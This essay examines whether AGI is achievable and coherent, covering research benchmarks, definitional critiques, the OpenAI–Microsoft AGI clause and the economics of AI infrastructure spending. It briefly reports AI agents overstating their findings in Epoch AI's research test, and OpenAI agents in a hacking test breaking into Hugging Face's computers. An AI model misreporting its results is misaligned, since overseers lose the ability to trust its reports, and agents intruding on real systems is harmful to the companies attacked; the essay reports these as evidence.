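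An LLM that keeps notes is still not learning in the way a person does. A person who learns a new software library remembers it, but when an LLM works out the same library from its documentation, its weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) don't change, so the next user has to give it the same help. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. Narayanan and Kapoor described it as an open research problem in 2025, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* reports that Hassabis counts it among the missing breakthroughs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes it among six problems on which LLMs had supposedly made no progress at all. That claim was too strong even then for reasoning-related problems such as generalisation, but it was about right for memory,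 where GPT-5 scored zero on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

The results of 2026 don't refute this complaint. The Riemann proof and the exam scores show what models can do when given a problem, and in a long project the growing body of code can presumably serve as a memory. chrhenning concludes in *Continual Learning* that the gap makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict. Forecasters can at least extrapolate from a score that rises from 8% to 74%, but not from a score of zero.

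### Can AI supply what is missing?

Whether current methods can reach AGI depends a lot on what counts as a current method. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts advances into routine engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024, and rare "paradigm shifts" that reshape the field. If companies reach AGI after two more standard breakthroughs, scaling alone will not have been enough, as 76% of AAAI's survey respondents expected, but the companies will still have been right that they could get there. Newport's argument needs the stronger claim that the missing innovations are too many or too hard to come soon, so he has to reject the possibility that AI will find them.

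Epoch AI tested this possibility fairly directly by asking AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen it. They could run their own experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and Epoch then compared how much their best idea and the human technique each improved results.

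GPT-5.6 Sol's idea achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both agents also overstated their findings in their write-ups, which is a further problem for a company that hopes to let AI do research unsupervised. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human technique. The experiment compared the agents with only one human technique, and another might have been easier to match.

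Other tests support the same conclusion, however. A Princeton project called CRUX gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both attempts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that earlier tests, which made agents look more capable, used narrow tasks on which success was easy to verify. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let several models run research projects without internet access and found that they differed greatly in how well they chose and interpreted experiments. None came up with a fundamentally new method.

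AI is much more useful when people supply the ideas. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by a group that measures AI abilities, gave participants eight hours to make a program for training models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Faster researchers may find the missing breakthroughs sooner, even if AI never has an original idea. That possibility is more modest than the one Newport attacks, and his argument doesn't rule it out.

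The length of task that AI can handle has also grown very fast. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that a model completes about half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take.

| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
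| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |

That is more than a thousandfold increase in about four years, though most employers would not accept a 50% failure rate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising quickly and getting harder to measure.

For now, AI can carry out research that someone else designed but does poorly when it has to come up with the idea. Newport is right that the companies haven't shown that their models can supply the missing innovations. But he hasn't shown that they can't, and others were equally sure that LLMs would never reason deeply.

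### Already here, or still years away?

Some scholars think AGI has arrived. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in 2026. We credit people with general intelligence even though nobody is an expert in everything and everybody makes mistakes, and Chen and colleagues see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard. They also don't require a model to think the way people do.

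Their argument answers Mueller well. If "general" meant able to do anything, no person would have general intelligence either, so it must mean something weaker, which a machine might have. The argument is less persuasive about work, because an employer who hires a brilliant but forgetful graduate still expects the graduate to know the job better after six months.

Epoch AI has compared models with employees by giving them its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading the results as it would grade a colleague's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including the two with the highest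 scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is a small research organisation whose work isn't typical of the economy. But it is the kind of desk work that should be easiest for AI, so AI that meets OpenAI's economic definition of AGI still looks some way off.

When AGI might arrive is much less certain than it was. The earliest date in the forecast that Senator Blumenthal repeated in 2024 was September 2025, and no system had met OpenAI's definition by then. But some progress has also come sooner than the most cautious forecasters expected. Researchers surveyed in 2023 thought that AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open-source language model on its own as soon as 2028. By 2026, the agents in Epoch's test were designing and running training experiments themselves. If the researchers were at least two years too cautious about that, their date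 of 2047 for everything else deserves less trust, although learning on the job may be much harder than fine-tuning.

In early 2025, it was safe to say that AGI was not imminent. The claim now needs a definition of AGI and a time frame. A machine that could replace most office workers will probably not arrive next year. But ruling one out for the next ten years requires predicting how long AI will take to achieve continual learning and original research, and such predictions have a poor record.

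### The objections that better models leave alone

Progress in AI has not settled whether AGI is a coherent idea. In 2026 Chen and colleagues concluded that the best AI systems were already AGI, while Newport looked at much the same technology and saw no route to the kind of machine the companies promise. Higher exam scores won't resolve this disagreement, because the two sides judge AGI by different criteria. Salvaggio describes an earlier conversation in which the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to the Biden White House, went through about half a dozen descriptions of AGI. They ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a description that Salvaggio says would cover a pocket calculator.

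Still, a vague word can refer to something real. "Middle-aged" has no exact boundary, but people do reach middle age. Anyone who dislikes the word AGI can ask instead whether AI will be able to do a paralegal's whole job by 2030, which is a meaningful question even if Mueller is right. His objection works best against people who treat AGI as a single thing that a laboratory will one day switch on.

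Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has held up well over the last eighteen months, and some of the evidence against other sceptics supports it. If Chen and colleagues are right that AGI has arrived, most businesses didn't notice. Hong and colleagues say that the economic impact of AI seems to be growing more slowly than the list of tests on which it beats people. Even the Riemann proof fits this pattern, because finding it took less time than understanding it will. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas.

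*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, objects that "normal technology" seems an odd name for what Narayanan himself forecasts. In an interview, he described a future in which chief executives hand most big decisions to AI advisers. The post argues that a system that could be trusted with such decisions would surely be AGI, or very close to it. The complaint about the name is fair, but it does little to weaken the argument about milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor said that no particular level of ability would mark the start of AI's effects, not that AI would stay weak.

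A stronger objection is that AI can have some effects before firms adopt it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Newport blames reckless experimenters for the attack and expects more "cyber mayhem" of the same sort. The attack affected Hugging Face without the company having to buy a product or retrain its staff, so slow diffusion describes AI's benefits better than its dangers. But the attack happened without AGI, so it doesn't support the idea that the effects begin with AGI.

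The authors raised the possibility that would most seriously prove them wrong, which is that AI could automate AI research and speed it up without limit. They wrote that AI's impact might then jump suddenly, even if most of the economy was slow to adopt it. They wanted an early warning system for this and pointed out that definitions of AGI don't provide one, because a system could meet the definitions and be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting them. Tests like Epoch's and CRUX's come close to what they asked for. An agent that matched the human technique in Epoch's experiment and then kept finding better ones would be strong evidence against their view, whether or not anybody called it AGI.

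## Does an undefined goal lead to bad decisions?

Even if AGI is achievable, a goal that its pursuers can't define may be a poor guide to which research to do, how much to spend on it and when to stop. Sixteen researchers, two of them at Google, made this argument most fully in a paper at a leading machine-learning conference. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) describes six "traps" that keep a research field from choosing worthwhile goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

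### Six traps

The "illusion of consensus" arises when people use the same word, assume they want the same thing and so never discuss what they want. Computer scientists once had this problem with fairness, but they now widely accept that different mathematical definitions of a fair algorithm conflict, and that choosing one means choosing between values. AGI has had much less of this scrutiny. For example, the commission that urged Congress to race to AGI used that term but then described superintelligence.

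"Supercharging bad science" concerns claims that are hard to refute because nobody has defined them precisely. One group of researchers took a model's ability to link objects with a broader visual context as evidence of "imagination". They had not shown that this ability corresponds to human imagination, and the word made a modest result sound like a human faculty. Vagueness also makes it harder to tell exploring from testing. A team may try many variations until one improves a score, then present the improvement as if they had predicted it. Calling the result a step towards AGI makes it even harder for readers to work out what the experiment tested.

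Researchers make the mistake of "presuming value-neutrality" when they treat a judgement about what matters as a technical question. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 formula for "universal intelligence" scores a system on how well it achieves goals across many possible environments, with more weight on simpler ones. That weighting is a decision about which abilities deserve credit, even though it looks like pure mathematics. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health, which nobody can define without some view of what is good for people.

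A goal can also prevail for reasons that have little to do with its merits, which the paper calls the "goal lottery". For decades, most researchers neglected deep learning, the technique behind today's models, for reasons that turned out to be wrong. It revived in the 2010s partly because chips that could do many calculations in parallel had become widely available. The paper suggests that incentives can distort goals as badly as luck. OpenAI's definition of AGI measures success by economic value, which suits a company that must raise money but is a debatable basis for choosing research.

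"Generality debt" is named after technical debt, the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take shortcuts. Developers who call a system general can put off deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight things "general" might mean, from handling many tasks to coping with data the system never saw in training. The decision can't be put off any longer once someone has to test the system. An engineer can test a pump under the conditions in which it will run, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has no normal conditions to test it under.

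The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving people out of decisions about what AI should do. The paper's example is photo software from companies including Google and Apple that labelled Black people as gorillas, a fault that persisted more than eight years after its discovery. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues expect AGI to make exclusion worse because its developers promise to replace experts in every field, often without consulting them, and because universities cannot afford to train the largest models.

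### How much of this is evidence?

Bad science, the goal lottery and exclusion have the most evidence behind them. Researchers have documented test questions leaking into training data, for example, and the photo software did fail. But nearly all of this evidence concerns AI research in general, and the photo-sorting software was not an attempt to build AGI.

There is good evidence for the part of the illusion-of-consensus argument that says definitions of AGI conflict, but much weaker evidence that the conflict misleads decision-makers. The paper itself says that Morris and colleagues, who proposed Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, avoided this problem while keeping AGI as a goal. The points about value-neutrality and generality debt are mostly conceptual. That doesn't weaken them, since it takes no experiment to show that a definition of intelligence involves choices, but they don't show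 how much harm those choices have done.

The claim that AGI aggravates all six traps is supported only by argument. Someone could test part of it by comparing papers that present their results as progress towards AGI with similar papers that don't, and checking which results other teams can reproduce. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't make this comparison. This is a serious gap because only the harm that the goal adds counts as its cost.

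"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" recommends stating scientific, engineering and social goals specifically. It also recommends that the field pursue many goals by many methods, which could mean spreading computing power more evenly among them. Finally, it recommends giving users, affected communities and other disciplines a say in choosing the goals. Stating goals specifically would have little downside. Spreading computing power could have a large one if a model's ability depends on the size of its training run, because ten small runs may not reveal what one large run would.

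The paper concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid some of the traps. It rejects that solution partly because people like AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and partly because no definition, however careful, could remove the hype the word now carries. If researchers do want one overarching goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI. The paper defends this goal by arguing that researchers can break it into specific aims, since there are established ways to check whether a tool helps patients or students. But people who pursue AGI can also break their goal into specific aims by using tests of particular abilities.

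### A contract that depended on AGI

For seven years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which valuable rights depended on whether AGI existed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms back to July 2019, when OpenAI needed money for computing power. OpenAI wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it chose to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft instead. This is unusually direct evidence that the goal guided a business decision.

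Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page contract defined AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's charter did, in terms of "most economically valuable work". The text became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in a lawsuit between OpenAI and its co-founder Elon Musk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

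Suppose OpenAI had built a system that did most office work well but no physical work. OpenAI could have argued that office work was most of the valuable work in the economy, declared AGI and taken back the rights. Microsoft could have replied that the system couldn't do the work of nurses or electricians. Both readings fit the contract, and each company would have gained more by insisting on its own as the technology improved.

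Musk tried to exploit the same ambiguity. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* describes a 2024 lawsuit in which he asked a court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. When his dispute with OpenAI reached a jury in 2026, the issue was whether the company had broken its charitable promises. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that AGI was ever-present in the trial but hardly anyone discussed it directly. The judge dismissed the case after the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial ended without a ruling on what AGI means.

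By then the companies had already tried to make the term more concrete. A 2023 agreement introduced the $100 billion profit test, a figure roughly equal to the maximum profit owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the older definition, so a lucrative system that couldn't do most human work would not have qualified. The change protected Microsoft from losing its rights before OpenAI's technology could pay the early investors in full. The test made little sense as a measure of ability, because potential profits depend on competition as well as on what a system can do. If rivals had driven prices down, a system that could do every job might still not have counted as AGI.

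In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models even after such a declaration. Several other rights still depended on AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) published new terms that replaced those conditions with dates or dropped them.

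| Right | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

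The payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applies. OpenAI didn't say so outright, but its announcement never mentions AGI, and OpenAI says the new terms provide "greater predictability".

So an undefined goal produced a bad contract term, and both companies spent years managing the risk it created. The goal may also have limited competition. The 2025 announcement said Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently, which implies that it previously could not. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft has since begun building its own frontier models. Still, a partner might have agreed to such a restriction in any technology deal, even one that didn't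 mention AGI.

The damage to the two companies was small compared with their gains. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, and by October 2025 its share was worth about $135 billion. Nobody invoked the clause, and the companies negotiated its removal. The episode supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to be specific, at least where rights or money depend on a definition. It is weaker evidence that a vague goal leads a company to invest badly.

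### Who gains from a vague goal?

Some critics think AGI remains vague because vagueness is useful to its promoters. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people weren't organised to solve climate change and AI had a better chance. Opponents can't easily weigh that benefit against the emissions, because it comes with no date and no description of how AGI would help.

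Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how vagueness might keep money coming in. Ordinary hype fades fairly quickly because people find out whether the product works, but "deep hype" concerns a distant, loosely described future, so nobody can check the promise now. A company trying to make AGI can describe a disappointing chatbot as a step along the way, whereas a company trying to make insulin fails visibly if its drug doesn't control blood sugar. The AGI company can also attract one investor who hopes for household robots and another who hopes for new medicines, without choosing between those goals.

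The mechanism is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and relies on statements by AGI's promoters. These show how the promoters talk, but investors may have had other reasons for paying. AI Now cites a more telling case, Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. Investors valued it at $30 billion within about a year, though it had no product, so they must have been paying for its aim, his record as a researcher, or both. Microsoft probably didn't rely on a vague idea of AGI to justify its investment in OpenAI, because it had a precise financial target. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set that return as a goal.

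The other alleged benefit is lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to argue against rules. In 2024 California was considering a bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support industry-friendly candidates. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal.

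This shows that companies made the argument and that it served their interests. Evidence that it changed policy would be an official who changed position after hearing it, or a decision that went differently because of it. Transformer reports one official's reaction in detail, and it was unfavourable. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. The official concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

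The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that belief in AGI leads to lighter rules. Key members of the Biden administration took AGI seriously, and the administration imposed strict controls on exports of advanced chips, which the chipmaker Nvidia called "misguided". The Trump administration has been more eager to remove rules, but its AI adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Companies can warn about losing to China without mentioning AGI, and the warning can still persuade officials who reject the idea of AGI.

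Transformer's best evidence of influence concerns who worked in government. Under Biden, researchers who had worked on catastrophic risks took senior technology posts, and a foundation concerned with those risks paid for fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The same foundation is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Trump's AI appointees came largely from a circle of investors with stakes in the industry. These connections would help ideas about AI reach government, but the two groups brought different ideas and favoured different policies.

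Shared interest doesn't prove bad faith either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read essay predicting AGI and calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy, then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres. He profits if people believe his prediction, but he would have made the same investments if he sincerely believed it. The companies also don't all want the same thing. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) described AI development as a race with "no clear finish line" and asked for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. That request suggests Microsoft isn't using the vague finish line to avoid rules.

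### Broad aims and specific steps

Defenders of AGI can point out that broad goals have organised successful research before. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, set the goal of making machines simulate every feature of intelligence. Nobody achieved this in the following decades, but researchers who tried produced new programming languages, search methods and speech recognition. In 1971, the US government set out to conquer cancer, which turned out to be hundreds of diseases. The work was useful because individual projects had narrower aims, such as finding out whether a particular drug shrank a particular tumour.

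AI Now offers a counterexample in the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Reagan-era programme that spent a billion dollars on advancing AI and failed to meet its own goals. AI Now blames the programme's reliance on more computing power and data where new science was needed, but acknowledges that others explain the failure differently. A vague goal probably doesn't explain it, because the programme had concrete military projects, including a driverless vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. More computing power and data, which AI Now considers the wrong approach, later proved to be a large part of what made deep learning work.

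Good decisions seem to depend on whether people can turn the broad aim into steps whose success they can judge. AI companies say they do this. In July 2024 OpenAI told its staff about a scale of five levels, which The Decoder lists as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and systems that can do the work of an entire organisation. Managers said the company was about to reach the second. Without a definition of AGI, an engineer building an agent can still judge whether it can book a flight or fix a program.

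The levels are less exact than they look, though. Fortune (2024) noted that the work of an organisation doesn't appear on Google DeepMind's scale at all, and asked whether an AI that helped invent a cure for cancer would already count as AGI. "Innovator" could cover anything from suggesting a better battery coating to founding a new branch of physics. A laboratory's daily work depends on much narrower measures, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. With those, a team can tell whether last month's idea worked, but not whether it should be working on programming at all. The broad goal influences that choice, so its vagueness can still do harm.

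Specific goals can also lead to bad decisions. The $100 billion threshold was far more precise than "most economically valuable work", but it was a worse description of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the pursuit of top benchmark scores, which are about as specific as a goal can be. They are wary even of the ARC puzzles, whose supporters hoped to broaden research beyond the dominant methods, because media attention encourages companies to chase the score. A team that has promised a number may keep chasing it even after it turns out to be misleading, whereas a team with a vague goal can change course. So a specific goal helps only if someone also checks whether the measure tracks anything worth having. That is presumably why Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want many goals and more people choosing them.

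### The retreat from the word

The companies' leaders have made some of these complaints themselves. In February 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to award themselves an AGI milestone. The next month OpenAI wrote that it no longer saw AGI as a single moment but as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* contrasts these remarks with the two companies' contract of that October, which made exclusive rights and a share of OpenAI's revenue depend on a declaration of AGI. The companies had not published criteria for the expert panel or a list of its members.

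The contract is the one decision that clearly changed afterwards, but it changed late. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for recognising it remained the same. They dropped both two months later. The reason was probably commercial. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that by June the company had taken its first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Few investors would want OpenAI's largest partnership to depend on a panel's view of AGI.

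In research, OpenAI replaced AGI with a target that sounds more definite. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in late 2025 that they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and that they would define what that meant rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". This target is better because it specifies a job and a date. But they had not yet defined it, and their 2026 forecast for the same date has AI doing only part of the research, so it could come true with much less than a fully autonomous researcher.

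OpenAI's spending shows no sign of a retreat from AGI. In the same October 2025 deal, two months after Altman's remark, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Perhaps the word "AGI" never affected such decisions, and OpenAI would have bought the computing power for any sufficiently capable AI. Or perhaps OpenAI has the same aim and has only changed what it calls it. In either case, persuading companies to stop saying "AGI" would do little to change what they build. If OpenAI cancelled a large, promising experiment because no customer wanted the result, that would be stronger evidence that its aim had changed.

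## Can the money spent on AGI be earned back?

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2026, which is more than 2% of annual American GDP. If customers pay enough for ordinary AI products, the companies will recover the money whether or not anyone builds AGI. Otherwise, recovering part of it depends on AGI.

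### The cloud companies

The plans grew during the year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, sets the forecasts of January beside those of October.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
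| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend a trillion dollars in 2027. Even these companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running a business and investing in it, fell to $62 billion over the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year before. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

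Amazon justifies the spending by pointing to its customers. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes that AWS, its cloud business, which rents out computing power, can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, nearly doubling its revenue. He also says customers who buy AI services then buy more ordinary storage and networking. By Fitzgerald's count, neither Amazon nor Google mentioned superintelligence when presenting its results. Meta's case depends more on future improvements. It says its AI system, Muse, takes a great deal of computing power to run, and it is counting on a tenfold improvement in cost efficiency within a year to help make Muse profitable.

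Some of the biggest customers of Amazon, Google and the other cloud companies are laboratories trying to build AGI or something close to it. Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and OpenAI's October 2025 deal with Microsoft included another $250 billion of cloud services. To Google and Microsoft these are simply large orders. But if the laboratories placed them because they expect AGI, the goal is behind some of the cloud companies' spending too, even if those companies' own reasons for investing have nothing to do with it.

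### The laboratories' accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. OpenAI is still private, but its figures for the same quarter reached the press through investors. The adjusted margins in the table exclude share-based pay. Anthropic's also exclude the cost of matching employees' charitable donations.

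| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | 19% | −150% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | 15% | −109% |

Without the adjustments, Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and recorded $2.0 billion for the donations. In the first half of the year, the company had generated about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

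Anthropic's net losses look far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $94 billion of this was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had raised money by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose someone lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares, worth $10 each at the time. If the shares rise to $30, the note is worth $300, and the company records a $200 loss even though it has paid nothing. So Anthropic's reported losses were large largely because investors thought it was worth much more than before. Only about $1.3 billion of the loss came from operations.

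OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, or $1.09 for every dollar of revenue. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, adds that this excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and cautions that an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. The loss per dollar of revenue was an improvement on the previous quarter, when it was $1.50. OpenAI's forecasts are harder to trust. In October it reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

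### What Anthropic has promised to pay

The more worrying figure in Anthropic's filing is its $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo says they stretch over about two decades. About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments.

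Tully examined $630 billion of contracts in the October version of Anthropic's prospectus and found that 70% of them, by value, were non-cancellable. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If a law firm switches from Claude to a rival next month, Anthropic will still owe Google for the computers.

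Anthropic won't run out of money soon. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, twice what it owes over the following year. In November it also announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, including shares sold by existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026).

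If Anthropic paid its $895 billion in commitments evenly over ten years, it would pay about $90 billion a year. If computing continued to cost it 48% of revenue, as in the second quarter, it would need revenue of roughly $187 billion a year, nearly three times its third-quarter rate. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, so reaching that level doesn't obviously depend on AGI. The actual payments will be less even, and a bad year early on would matter more than a bad year later.

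Anthropic's shareholders need more growth than that. In *Anthropic*, a June analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculated that the company would need $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030 to justify its then valuation of $965 billion. Before the public sale, Tully reported an expected valuation of $1.8–2.0 trillion. Investors were still keen. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares finished their first day at just over $97, while American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows.

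In *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argues that the offering is absurd unless you believe Anthropic is about to win a race to build a godlike superintelligence. He was writing in September, from a press report on the draft prospectus, and predicted that the company wouldn't claim in writing to be profitable. The public version, released a month later, reported a quarterly operating profit. Gruber is wrong about the business, which, at least on the adjusted figures, sells a useful product for more than it costs to provide. His case against the share price is stronger, because the price assumes many more years of extraordinary growth.

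Anthropic's plan for that growth is close to the AGI goal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't close the loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this phrase for the point at which AI agents can build and train models themselves, which would be recursive self-improvement, and dates it only as "20XX?". In its amended prospectus, Anthropic says it may "imminently" reach a lesser milestone, its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Its model Claude Fable 5 did badly in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training technique, but AI can speed up research a great deal without coming up with the ideas.

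Anthropic shareholders who want a more cautious plan can't impose one. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organised by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board. The directors also have a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests against the public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. This arrangement might lead Anthropic to spend less than its investors want, and late in 2026 it did delay a training run. The arrangement could equally let the founders keep pursuing automated research after investors lose faith in it.

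### How much revenue would be enough?

A company that buys equipment has to earn back the price, plus a return for its investors, before the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. The sum resembles the one for a mortgage:

Yearly revenue needed = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L) / m

Here C is the cost, r is the yearly return that investors require, L is the number of years the equipment lasts, and m is the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs. Suppose a firm buys a $1,000 server that lasts five years, and its investors require a return of 10% a year. Five yearly payments of $264 would give them their money back with that return. If running costs take 40% of revenue, the firm must sell $440 of computing a year to make those payments.

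Under the same illustrative assumptions, the four companies would need about $321 billion of revenue a year for five years to earn back their $730 billion of spending for 2026.

| Assumption changed | Yearly revenue needed |
|---|---|
| None (10% return, five years, 60% left after costs) | $321 billion |
| Investors want 15% | $363 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $489 billion |
| Equipment lasts six years | $279 billion |
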